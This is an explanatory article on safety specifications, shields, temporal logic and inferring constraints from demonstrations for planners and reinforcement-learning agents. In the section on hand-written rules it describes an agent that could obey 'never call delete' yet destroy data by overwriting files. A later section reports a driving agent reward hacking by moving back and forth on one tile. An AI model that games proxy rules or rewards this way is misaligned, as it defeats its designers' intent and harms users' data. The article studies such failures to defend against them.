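# Learning Safety Specifications from Data for Planners and Shields

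## What is a safety specification, and what do planners and shields do with it?

A safety specification states, in a form a machine can check, what an automated system must not do. Examples are "the robot stays off the epoxy floor" and, once someone has defined how to measure the distance, "the car never touches an obstacle." A planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal at low cost, and discards sequences that would violate the specification. A shield checks each action a decision-maker proposes at run time and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones, without pursuing a goal itself. Robotics papers often call it a safety filter. Engineers have usually written specifications by hand, but a program can also infer them from data.

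### A car that needs 40 metres

A state is a description of the situation at one moment. An action is a single choice the system makes, such as a braking command or a call to a software tool with particular arguments. The dynamics are the rule for how a state and an action lead to the next state, and a trace is the record of states, actions and outcomes in one run. An event is a named occurrence in the world, such as a collision or a data leak. Events are distinct from actions because a collision can follow from a choice made several seconds earlier, and this delay causes much of the difficulty in enforcing safety.

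Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, which is 20²/(2×5) = 40 m. The failure set contains the states in which the forbidden event has already happened, which here means the gap is zero. The unsafe set is larger because it contains every state from which no action can prevent failure. At 20 m/s that includes every gap under 40 m, and at 10 m/s only gaps under 10 m. (At exactly 40 m the car stops just as it touches the obstacle, and it makes little difference whether that case counts as safe or unsafe.) A car travelling at 20 m/s with a 30 m gap can no longer avoid the crash, so its state is in the unsafe set but not yet in the failure set.

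Names for these sets vary. Control engineers call the unsafe set the backward reachable tube. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an overview by several of the method's developers, uses "unsafe" only for the failure states and "dangerous" for states that inevitably lead to them. A constraint is a function or set that marks states, or pairs of state and action, as forbidden, such as "gap smaller than speed squared over ten" for the car.

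The car's dynamics are deterministic. When chance matters, the standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. These probabilities don't depend on how the system reached its current state. In the running example of Könighofer and colleagues, a delivery drone flies over a grid of city blocks in a southwest wind. Next to a building, the action "north" moves the drone north with some probability *p*, and otherwise the wind pushes it diagonally into the wall. Most such models also attach a reward to each step. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Without an outside check, a drone that learns this way will fly into walls while learning to avoid them.

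### Always, eventually, until

"The gap is never zero" is a rule about each moment separately. Other rules concern order and duration, and engineers write these in temporal logic, a formal language whose formulas are true or false of a whole trace. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) explains the most common variety, linear temporal logic, with the example of a mobile robot that patrols an office. Formulas are built from yes-or-no statements such as "the robot is in the kitchen". "Always *p*" holds if *p* is true at every step, as in "always within wifi range". "Eventually *p*" holds if *p* is true now or at some later step. "*p* until *q*" holds if *q* comes true at some step and *p* is true at every step before it. Negating *p* in "*p* until *q*" gives a rule about order. For example, "not in the meeting room until in the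 kitchen" keeps the robot out of the meeting room until it has visited the kitchen.

"Until" requires B to happen, so a robot that stands in the corridor forever, doing neither A nor B, violates the formula. Someone who only wants "never A before B" has to add the alternative "or never A at all". Without that addition, the formula is not technically a safety rule. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition: every trace that violates a safety formula has a bad prefix, which is a finite opening stretch that no continuation can repair. A collision completes a bad prefix, but standing in a corridor never does, since the robot might still go on to do B. The requirement that B eventually happen is called a liveness property. A shield cannot by itself make a drone arrive, but it can stop the drone from draining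 its battery on the way, which would make arrival impossible.

Signal temporal logic handles continuous quantities. It replaces the yes-or-no statements with thresholds on measurements, and each operator can carry a time window. It also gives every trace a score, called its robustness. For "the gap is always at least zero", the score is the smallest gap in the trace, so a car that stops with a 3 m gap scores 3. A negative score means the trace violates the specification.

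### From a formula to an automaton

To check a formula step by step, software translates it into a safety automaton. This is a small machine with a finite number of memory states, a rule for moving between them at each new observation, and an error state that marks a violation. The standard example comes from Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. A hot-water tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Its inflow valve wears out if it switches too often, so after every switch it must keep its new setting for three seconds. With G for "always" and X for "at the next step", one half of the valve rule is

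G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must also be closed in the two seconds after that. The other half swaps the two words. To track the rule, an automaton needs to remember only the valve's position and how long it has held it:

| Valve so far | Next reading: open | Next reading: closed |
|---|---|---|
| closed for 1 s | error | closed for 2 s |
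| closed for 2 s | error | closed for 3 s or more |
| closed for 3 s or more | open for 1 s | closed for 3 s or more |
| open for 1 s | open for 2 s | error |
| open for 2 s | open for 3 s or more | error |
| open for 3 s or more | open for 3 s or more | closed for 1 s |

A full or empty tank leads to the error state from any row.

A planner can use the automaton directly. Tumova and colleagues describe a planner that pairs every state of its world model with every state of the automaton and searches the resulting graph for a path that satisfies the formula. It then translates the path back into actions. Depending on what the user wants, the search may stop at any acceptable plan or look for an optimal one. If no plan satisfies the formula, the planner can look for the one that violates it least.

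On its own, though, the automaton is only a monitor. It detects an overflow when the water reaches the rim, which is too late to prevent it.

### How a shield looks ahead

In 2015, Bloem and colleagues proposed shields for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to inputs. Alshiekh and colleagues later applied the idea to reinforcement learning. In their construction, the engineer supplies the formula and an abstract model of the environment, which can be very coarse. For the tank, the model contains the flow limits: between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, none flows in while it is closed, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The model omits the heater's energy use, which the learner is supposed to minimise.

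A program then combines the model and the automaton into a two-player game. Each position in the game consists of a tank state and an automaton state. The controller chooses the valve setting, the environment replies with anything the model permits, and the controller loses if the automaton reaches its error state. For the tank, the game has 602 positions. To solve it, the program starts with the set of lost positions and works backwards. It adds every position in which, whatever the controller does, the environment has a reply that leads into the set. It repeats this step until there are no more positions to add, which takes time proportional to the size of the game. The final set is the unsafe set, and the positions outside it form the winning region. An action is safe if it leads into the winning region no matter how the environment replies.

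In the finished shield, the valve may not open when the level is above 93 litres. This limit follows from the specification's rules together, though none of them states it. Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, at worst 2 litres per second with nothing flowing out, so the level can rise by 6 litres, which would fill the tank from 94. By the same reasoning, the valve must stay open until the tank holds 4 litres, because closing it can lower the level by 3 litres. Similarly, if the car makes one decision per second, "keep going at 20 m/s" is safe only if the gap is at least 60 m, because the car covers 20 m in that second and must have at least 40 m left.

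The shield can apply this knowledge either before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the agent choose any action and overrides the choice only if it is unsafe. A post-shield is easier to add to an existing system, and it works even on an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. But overriding interferes with learning, because the agent receives the reward for an action it did not pick. Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting the reward to the action the shield substituted. Alshiekh and colleagues also tried penalizing the agent for the rejected choice, and noted that under either scheme the shield has to stay on after training, since the final policy may still contain unsafe choices.

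They ran small tests on grid worlds, a simulated car circling a block, the Atari game *Seaquest* and the tank. The program computed the grid-world, car and tank shields in about two seconds or less. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In most of the tests, the shielded agents also learned faster.

### What the guarantee rests on

Proofs show that no agent behind this kind of shield can violate the specification, and that the shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation under the model. Both proofs assume that the specification is correct and that the model covers everything the real environment can do. When the specification is inferred from data, the first assumption is also in doubt. If the real tank does something the model rules out, the game moves to a position that the controller wins by definition,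 and from there the shield permits every action. This is reasonable in a proof about environments that fit the model, but it leaves the real tank unprotected when the model is wrong.

Suppose the road is wet and the car brakes at only 4 m/s², so it now needs 50 m to stop. A shield built for 5 m/s² lets the car get as close as 40 m to an obstacle at full speed, and the car then hits it at about 9 m/s. Letting an unsafe case through like this is called a miss. A shield built for 4 m/s² would cause false alarms on a dry road, blocking safe cases at every gap between 40 and 50 m. A shield also cannot make up for faulty perception. Könighofer and colleagues point out that it can keep the system out of any state labelled "collision", but cannot ensure that a camera has classified an object correctly.

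Alshiekh and colleagues said the main downside of their method is that it needs a model. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, avoided building one by hand. Their program infers an automaton from the agent's own runs and rebuilds the shield as the runs accumulate. This reduced accidents during training, but the shield can't block a failure until similar ones have occurred in those runs.

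### When some risk is unavoidable

A classical shield treats an improbable failure like a certain one, so it may forbid nearly every action in a gusty wind. In one demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a zero-risk shield sent a drone on a long detour around a building. Shields that tolerated a 3% or 5% chance of a crash within 20 steps let the drone fly between buildings and earn more reward.

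A shield can approve every action an agent takes and still let the total risk exceed its limit. Suppose an agent chooses at each of four steps between action A, which is harmless, and action B, which fails one time in ten. The limit for the whole run is 10%. A shield that permits any action after which the remaining risk *can* stay within 10% will permit B at every step, because the agent could always switch to A afterwards. An agent that chooses B every time fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34%.

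Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) showed in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that the usual probabilistic shields, which judge each action by how much it raises the risk, do not guarantee any particular level of safety. They also proved that no shield of the ordinary kind can both keep every agent within the risk limit and avoid restricting any agent that is already safe. Their counterexample amounts to a coin toss that sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, under a limit of 50%. An agent that would take the fatal action in only one room is within the limit, but an agent that would take it in both is certain to fail. The shield has information only about the room the agent entered, so it cannot distinguish between the two agents.

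Their own shields keep the guarantee but are somewhat less permissive. They add permitted choices one at a time, from logs or during operation, as long as the total stays under the limit. On a drone-delivery task with a limit of 20% and a reckless agent, the classical shield allowed 21% of the agent's actions. A shield built from logs allowed 66% and stayed within the limit. One of the older probabilistic shields allowed every action and ended at 24%.

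Hamel-De le Court and colleagues get around the impossibility by having the agent declare in advance how it will divide its violation budget among the possible next states. The shield then enforces that division. In the coin-toss case, the agent could assign all the risk to the first room and none to the second. They prove that such a shield is safe and, under further assumptions, blocks no safe policy. The transition probabilities can be estimated from samples if the shield is built from intervals that contain the true values at a chosen confidence level, 95% in their experiments. Shields built from single best estimates often missed the safety target when there were few samples. With too few samples, the intervals can be so wide that no shield exists.

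*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) recomputes the shield while the agent is still gathering data. Its tests show that a shield with a short lookahead can miss danger. One task offers a choice between a safe road and a more rewarding, risky one, each 100 steps long. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the final policy ended in an unsafe state 40.1% of the time. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more it never did, but the reward fell by roughly half. The car has the same problem, since it needs four seconds to stop and a one-second lookahead is too short to detect the danger of a 30 m gap. In both of these 2026 methods, only the probabilities come from data, and a person still writes down what counts as a failure.

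## How does a learned specification differ from a hand-written one?

A person states the content of a hand-written specification directly, as a rule, a formula or a number. In a learned specification, a program infers some or all of the content from data. Often the program infers only some of it, because a specification has several parts and an engineer can write a few of them by hand.

### Vocabulary, formula, thresholds and labels

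The office robot of Tumova and colleagues has the rule "always within wifi range". Before anyone can write this rule, someone has to decide that "within wifi range" is worth including as a predicate, which is a yes-or-no statement about the situation. The vocabulary is the list of predicates. The formula combines them with words like "always" and "until". The thresholds are the numbers, such as the distance from the router at which the robot counts as out of range, or the risk that a probabilistic shield allows. The labels record which predicates hold in a given state. A distance measurement is enough to label "within wifi range", but labeling "at a safe distance from a human" probably requires a camera and a person detector, and those labels are only as accurate as the detector.

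A program can learn a specification's labels, thresholds or formula from data. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, describes specifications with written logic on top of neural networks that learn which physical states a human concept covers, so only these labels come from data. Other methods fit the thresholds in a fixed formula template, or learn the formula with fixed thresholds. The method in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) learns the formula and thresholds together, for tasks such as a robot arm filling a cup, grasping it and delivering it. A person must still choose the number of predicates and the quantity each one measures.

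*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses no named predicates. Its method marks as suspect every state close to one where a person stopped the robot, and it can measure closeness in a neural network's representation of a camera image. An engineer still chooses the measure of closeness.

In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026) combine learned and hand-written parts in a single specification. Their example is an underwater robot that should visit a shipwreck and a school of fish while avoiding coral. A program learns the task from demonstrations, as an automaton with probabilities on its transitions. A person supplies the predicates, labels and safety rules. The program enforces those rules at every stage of learning, so the finished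 automaton never contains a behaviour they forbid.

When a language model translates an English sentence or a manual into a formula, the formula still counts as hand-written because a person decided its content, although the translation can introduce errors.

### Learning the dynamics under a written specification

A shield needs both a specification and a model of the environment, and much of the work on "learned shields" learns only the model. If a program learns from braking records that the car stops more slowly on a wet road than the engineer assumed, the set of unsafe states grows, but the forbidden event is still the one a person wrote down, a gap of zero. The software described in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still requires the user to supply the safety property and the probability threshold.

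In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) tested a learned model on 24 grid worlds in which an agent must cross slippery tiles to a goal without falling into a pit. They wrote the formula, "never a pit", and a function that reduces each position to its terrain type and the directions of any adjacent pits. They also set the shield to look two steps ahead and block an action if its chance of avoiding the pits is less than 95% of the best available action's chance.

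The program learned the Markov decision process behind the grid. It arranged the agent's traces in a tree, where traces with the same beginning shared a branch. It counted how often each branch occurred, merged points whose continuations did not differ statistically, and turned the counts into probabilities. After every 1,000 training episodes, it repeated this with all the traces so far and built a new shield. During training, the shield treated actions with unknown effects as harmless, because otherwise the agent could not explore. Tappler and colleagues propose treating such actions as harmful when the shield is used permanently after training.

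The shield's benefit depended on the map. In the smallest zigzag and walled grids, it made almost no difference. In the two largest zigzag grids, agents without a shield still did not reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes, while shielded agents did better on average and fell into fewer pits. On a third kind of map, with slippery shortcuts, shielded and unshielded agents performed about the same at every size, perhaps because the pits were further from the best routes. The method can't rule out violations, since the agent has to fall into some pits before the model includes them.

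That shield uses estimated probabilities without allowing for error in the estimates. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024) accounts for this error and also handles continuous states. The method fits a Gaussian process to samples of single steps, using a neural network to transform the inputs. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives each prediction a margin of error. The method then divides the state space into cells and computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of moving from one cell to another under each action. The bounds account for random noise, the model's error and the coarseness of the cells. Finally, the method removes actions until the worst-case probability of a violation within those bounds is below 5%. It reports states where no action meets this limit as unverified.

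In Reed and Lahijanian's largest test, a simulated satellite switches between 35 operating modes, and the program had 125,000 samples of each. They chose six quantities to describe the satellite's state, defined the unsafe labels as power below 20% and normalised reaction-wheel speed above 1.2, and required the satellite to stay safe for the next two time steps. They then let 1,000 satellites pick modes at random for ten orbits. Every unshielded satellite failed, usually from loss of power, and every shielded one survived. However, when they changed the formula to "remain safe for all time", the program found no safe action. Reed and Lahijanian suspect the choice of quantities, since normalised wheel speed leaves out the direction of spin. If so, the hand-chosen quantities limited what the learned part could be used to prove.

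*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) combines hand-written and learned parts in a safety monitor for language-model agents. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Experts define the predicates and the unsafe states, and a program learns a Markov chain from traces. The chain gives the probability of each next state but contains no actions. At run time, the monitor computes the probability that the run will stay safe and intervenes when it drops below a threshold set by the user. In household tasks, intervening by prompting the agent again cut unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. A stricter setting that halted the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 94% but reduced task completion further. Because the chain describes the agent and its surroundings together, a different agent in the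 same kitchen would need new traces.

| Method | Vocabulary | Formula | Thresholds | Labels | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tappler and colleagues | written | written | written | written | learned |
| Reed and Lahijanian | written | written | written | written | learned |
| Wang and colleagues | written | written | written | written | learned, with the agent's behaviour |
| Watanabe and colleagues | written | safety rules written, task learned | written | written | written |
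| Chou and colleagues | mostly written | learned | learned | follow from the thresholds | written |

### What the data can reveal

Safe demonstrations directly show only that some behaviour is allowed. An expert who never drove through a field may have had no reason to, even if driving there was permitted. To infer a prohibition, a program has to assume that the expert was pursuing a goal efficiently, so that a detour is evidence that the shorter route was forbidden. Even then, many sets of constraints fit the same demonstrations, which is why Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, call the problem ill-posed.

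Traces labeled safe or unsafe give direct evidence of what is forbidden, but a label on the whole trace does not show which step was at fault. Unsafe traces are also awkward to collect on real hardware because, as Chou and colleagues note, asking a demonstrator to spill a drink or hit an obstacle can be dangerous. A trace may also be labeled safe only because the robot did little. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, between half and four-fifths of the apparent safety of each policy tested without task-specific training came from runs in which the robot never engaged an object relevant to the task. A learner given such runs as examples of safety could learn that it is safest to do nothing. Adding demonstrations also affected safety and task completion differently in that benchmark, which suggests that covering dangerous situations matters more than the number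 of demonstrations.

Human interventions show when a robot's run becomes unsafe. In the method of Feldman and colleagues, a person watches the runs, possibly in simulation, and stops any that become unsafe, and the program records the state at that moment. A cautious observer stops the robot earlier than a relaxed one, so the learned region depends on how cautious the observer is. If the observer takes over the controls, the recorded actions also suggest what the robot should have done. Neither form of intervention provides evidence about situations the robot never encountered.

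Preferences are cheaper to collect, since a person only has to say which of two runs is better. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, examine the usual way of learning from them, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each run a cost C and sets the probability that people prefer run 1 to run 2 at

1 / (1 + e^(C₁ − C₂)).

This formula uses only the difference in cost between two runs, so adding 10 to every run's cost would not change its predictions. Comparisons alone therefore can't determine the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable costs, so methods of this type also collect safe/unsafe labels for single runs.

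That still leaves a problem if the limit applies to the average cost. Suppose nine runs out of ten cost 1 each, the tenth is a crash that costs 21, and the average may not exceed 2. The true average is 3. A model that estimates the crash at 6 still ranks every run correctly and places only the crash above 2, but its average is 1.5, so it approves a policy that breaks the limit. Li and colleagues argue that such skewed costs are typical, because one collision tends to lead to others and the worst runs are far worse than the rest. They propose a training rule that pushes the estimated cost of unsafe runs well past the limit. Preferences can also mix safety with other things people like, such as speed. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that earlier methods need someone to separate the task from safety in advance, for instance by asking for two kinds of preference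 label.

Records of past failures are evidence of what can go wrong, without anyone having to imagine it first. However, a crash report gives the state at impact, when it is already too late to brake. Feldman and colleagues mention one workaround, which is to mark the state several time steps before the failure. The records also don't include accidents that haven't happened yet.

### How each kind goes wrong

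People who write rules leave cases out. Some cases are hard to put into words or numbers, such as how a surgical robot may press on soft tissue, or which camera images will cause a robot to drop what it is holding. Writers also fall back on proxies, which are easier to define than what they care about. For example, a software agent might be given the rule "never call the delete command" as a proxy for "never destroy the user's data". The agent could obey this rule and still destroy data by overwriting a file with an empty one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* connects this problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A proxy that works in ordinary conditions can fail under a capable planner, because the planner searches through many plans and may well find one that satisfies the rule but defeats its purpose.

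A learned rule may generalize too much or too little from its data. Baert and colleagues learn constraints by drawing boxes around the feature values that occur in expert traces and forbidding everything outside. More detailed boxes fit the expert traces more closely, but they start to forbid harmless situations that the traces don't include. Constraints learned from robots pushing a physical box were also too strict for robots that only had to reach a goal.

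The same researchers applied their method to recordings of traffic on German motorways, and some of the rules it produced reflect drivers' habits. One forbids any speed below 20.67 m/s, about 74 km/h. Read literally, it forbids slowing down for a traffic jam. Another forbids staying in the right-hand lane when the left-hand lane is clear far ahead and behind, which Baert and colleagues call debatable. Still, cars trained with the learned rules left the road and collided less than cars trained with a reward function that engineers had designed to penalise exactly those two events. The odd rules evidently did little harm in traffic like that in the recordings, but a traffic jam would be a much harder test.

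### The case for writing by hand

An auditor can read a hand-written rule such as "power never below 20%" and ask the engineer who chose the number why it is 20, but a neural network that assigns costs to states has no such line to question. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* lists further difficulties with learning a reward function as the specification: most kinds of data, even in unlimited quantity, are consistent with several reward functions, and many algorithms are sensitive to their assumptions about how people produced the data. A program that learns from failures also needs examples, which are scarce for rare catastrophes, whereas a city can forbid drones over crowds before one has ever fallen on a crowd.

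Some of these objections apply to opaque models rather than to learning itself. The motorway rules were learned as a readable formula, so the researchers could spot the one about the left-hand lane. Even a readable specification doesn't help an auditor much with omissions, because noticing a missing rule is harder than checking one that is there. Watanabe and colleagues add that writing a correct formal specification takes domain expertise, and experts make mistakes too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using AI systems to propose rules, criticise them and find cases where two candidate rules disagree, with people auditing the result. A named person can also approve a learned specification, although that person is responsible for the data and the tests more than for each clause.

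The argument from rare catastrophes is harder to answer. Simulation can supply failures without damage, but only the kinds its builders thought to include. The most practical reply is to divide the work as Watanabe and colleagues do. People write the few prohibitions that must hold from the first day, and a program learns the other rules but cannot override the written ones. This works only for catastrophes that someone can describe in the available vocabulary, so a drone that has no label for crowds cannot apply the rule "never fly over a crowd".

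## How can a constraint be inferred from safe demonstrations?

Safe demonstrations contain no forbidden behaviour, so a program has to infer prohibitions from the rewards an expert passed up. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an agent that can reach its goal over either of two bridges. The lower bridge is quicker, but in the real world a lion occupies it. The simulator leaves out the lion, so an agent trained there learns to take the lower bridge. The expert knows about the lion and takes the slower upper bridge. A program can infer from this detour that the lower bridge is probably forbidden, without knowing why.

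This only works if the program knows what the expert wanted, so most methods assume a known reward function and infer only the constraint. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that without a known reward, various combinations of reward and constraint could account for the same demonstrations. For example, the expert may take the upper bridge for the view, not to avoid a lion.

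### Cheaper routes the expert did not take

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turns this reasoning into an algorithm for robots. A trajectory here is any possible trace, whether or not anyone has run it. The algorithm needs the cost function, the dynamics, the limits on the controls, and the start and goal of each task. If a demonstration is the lowest-cost safe trajectory, then any lower-cost trajectory that meets all these known conditions must break an unknown constraint, because otherwise the expert would have chosen it.

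The algorithm uses hit-and-run sampling to collect trajectories that score better on the task objective than the demonstration. It starts with one of them, changes it in a random direction by a random amount that keeps its score better than the demonstration's, and repeats. It also divides the state space into cells and looks for a way to mark each cell as allowed or forbidden. Every cell on a demonstration has to be allowed, and every better-scoring trajectory has to contain at least one forbidden cell. To find out which cells are certainly forbidden, the algorithm marks each one as allowed in turn and checks whether the conditions can still hold. If they can't, the cell must be forbidden.

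A long trajectory is weak evidence because any of its cells might be the forbidden one. The algorithm therefore also samples trajectories that differ from a demonstration only in a short stretch. If a sampled trajectory differs from the demonstration at a single point, that point must be forbidden.

One test placed a U-shaped obstacle in a 5×5 grid, which has more than 33 million possible sets of forbidden cells. After four demonstrations, 256 sets were consistent with the cells the expert had visited, but only 3 of those also ruled out every trajectory that would have scored better on the task objective than the expert's. No further demonstration could distinguish between those three, because they differ only in two cells and no better-scoring trajectory passes through just one of them.

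Chou and colleagues also proved that the method can identify with certainty only an outer shell of the forbidden region, no thicker than the distance the robot can travel in one time step. To show that a deeper state is forbidden, the algorithm would need a trajectory on which every other state is known to be safe, but any trajectory that gets that far passes through other forbidden states first. A robot that stays out of a complete shell never reaches the interior, so gaps in the shell are a bigger problem than its limited thickness. If the cost is path length, for example, the demonstrations give no evidence of an obstacle's long straight edge, because no path is shorter than the straight one beside it.

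Human demonstrators rarely minimize their objective exactly, so a trajectory with a slightly lower objective value may still be safe. When people steered a simulated car around a box, Chou and colleagues treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if its objective value was below 90% of the person's. Between 90% and 100%, the probability they assigned to it being unsafe fell from one to zero. The algorithm still recovered a usable outline of the box, but with larger errors than in any of their other tests.

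### Which constraint is most likely?

Several forbidden sets may remain after all this, and the program needs a reason to prefer one. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them by how probable they make the demonstrations. Their model of the expert comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. In this model the expert favours trajectories with high rewards but doesn't always choose the best one. A trajectory with total reward R has probability

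P = e^R / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^R over all possible trajectories. A constraint deletes the trajectories that violate it. This reduces Z to a smaller sum, Z(C), and makes each remaining trajectory more probable. The probability of N independent demonstrations is then

e^(total reward of the demonstrations) / Z(C)^N,

or zero if the constraint deletes any of them. The numerator is the same for every constraint, so the most likely constraint is the one with the smallest Z(C). In other words, it deletes as much probability as possible without deleting a demonstration.

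Suppose there are three routes, A, B and C, with rewards of −2, −4 and −4, and all three demonstrations take C.

| Forbidden | Z(C) | Probability of one demonstration | Probability of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.172 | 0.107 | 0.001 |
| A | 0.037 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| A and B | 0.018 | 1 | 1 |

Forbidding A makes the three demonstrations about 100 times more probable, and inferring this constraint is reasonable because the expert gave up reward by avoiding A. Forbidding B as well makes them another 8 times more probable, so likelihood alone favours forbidding both. But B gives no more reward than C, so the expert may have been indifferent between them. An indifferent expert who had to avoid A would choose C in all three demonstrations with probability 1/8.

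If the search can forbid any combination of states and actions, it always ends up forbidding everything the expert didn't do. Scobee and Sastry consider restricting it to a list of plausible constraints, or penalizing large ones. Their own solution is a greedy algorithm that adds one small constraint at a time, each of which rules out a single state, action or feature of the environment. The algorithm works as follows:

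1. Predict how the expert would behave under the constraints found so far.
2. For each candidate that no demonstration violates, calculate the share of predicted trajectories that would violate it at least once.
3. Add the candidate with the largest share.
4. Repeat until the next addition would barely improve the match between predicted and demonstrated behaviour.

Choosing constraints greedily can miss the best combination, but two rounds still delete at least 75% of the probability that the best pair would delete. This guarantee weakens with more rounds but never falls below about 63%.

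The algorithm measures the match with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted and demonstrated distributions are identical. In the three-route example, the divergence is 2.24 with no constraint, 0.69 with A forbidden, and 0 with both A and B forbidden. Scobee and Sastry stop when adding another constraint reduces the divergence by 0.1 or less, so their algorithm would forbid B. A threshold of 1 would leave B allowed, but it would also discard real constraints that have only a modest effect on behaviour. Collecting more demonstrations is a better way to avoid forbidding B by mistake. If B is allowed and the expert is indifferent between B and C, the chance that ten demonstrations all avoid B is only about one in a thousand, and a single demonstration that takes B is enough to show that it is allowed.

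Scobee and Sastry tested their constraint inference algorithm on a 9×9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. The constraints it found were correct, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so the expert would rarely have made that move even without the ban. With fewer demonstrations or a lower threshold, more of the inferred constraints were false.

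They also applied the algorithm to recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, treating the floor as a grid of one-foot squares. They estimated the reward function from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle but left some of its squares unmarked, because the marked ones already made people unlikely to walk through the rest. It also wrongly marked three squares elsewhere. A lower threshold could have filled in the obstacle, but might also have wrongly marked more squares.

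One careless demonstration can prevent the algorithm from inferring a real constraint. If a volunteer had stepped on the edge of the obstacle, the algorithm could never have marked that square as forbidden. The probability formula is also exact only in deterministic environments. When chance affects the outcome, the formula treats lucky events, such as a helpful gust of wind, as if the expert had chosen them. Later methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues correct this by modelling only the randomness in the expert's own choices.

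### The neural version

A robot with continuous joint angles has too many possible states for a program to check candidates one by one. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of constraints with a neural network, ζ, that scores each pair of state and action between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). A trajectory's score is the product of the scores of its steps, so one forbidden step brings the total close to zero. They put this score into the likelihood formula and derived the direction in which to adjust the network:

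(average gradient of log ζ over the demonstrations) − (average gradient of log ζ over the current policy's trajectories).

This raises the scores of the steps the expert takes and lowers the scores of the steps the policy takes. The adjustments cancel out where the expert and the policy behave alike.

Training uses two nested loops. The inner loop uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible under the current constraint. The outer loop compares this policy with the expert and updates the constraint. In a grid example from the survey, the first policy goes straight to the goal. The expert never used that route, so the program forbids part of it. The next policy takes another shortcut, which the program also forbids, and this repeats until the policy follows the expert's path.

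Training a new policy after every adjustment would take too long, so Anwar and colleagues reuse and reweight trajectories from an older policy, and train a new one only when those trajectories become too unrepresentative. They also add a term that pulls scores towards 1, so that the learned constraint forbids as little as possible.

One test involved reward hacking, where an agent collects reward in a way its designer didn't intend. The agent was supposed to drive laps around a track and earned 3 points each time it drove onto a marked tile. Without a constraint, it moved back and forth on one tile. With a constraint learned from an expert's laps, it drove laps as intended. The method also matched expert performance on two simulated robots, a "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". Both could run backwards more easily than forwards, but had to stay out of a region behind them.

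A known reward function is a strong assumption when the demonstrators want different things. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a method that drops this assumption. It groups the demonstrations and learns separate reward weights for each group, along with one set of constraints that all the groups share. If hurried and relaxed drivers both avoid the same lane, a shared constraint is a simpler explanation than each group separately disliking that lane.

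### How well the neural methods do

Nobody knows exactly which constraints real drivers obey, so recordings of them can't show whether a program has inferred the right ones. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained artificial experts under known constraints and had four methods learn from the experts' demonstrations. In five simulated robot tasks, the constraint was a boundary the robot must not cross. Two driving tasks were built from recordings of German motorways. One limited speed to 40 m/s, and the other required a gap of at least 20 m.

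The classifier method learns to distinguish the expert's traces from the policy's. The adversarial method is similar but subtracts a penalty from the reward instead of imposing a separate constraint. The maximum-entropy method comes from Anwar and colleagues. The variational method, which was new, learns a probability distribution over constraints to represent uncertainty about the constraint. The table gives the share of test runs in which the policy broke the true constraint.

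| Task | Classifier | Adversarial | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 47% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 58% | 100% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
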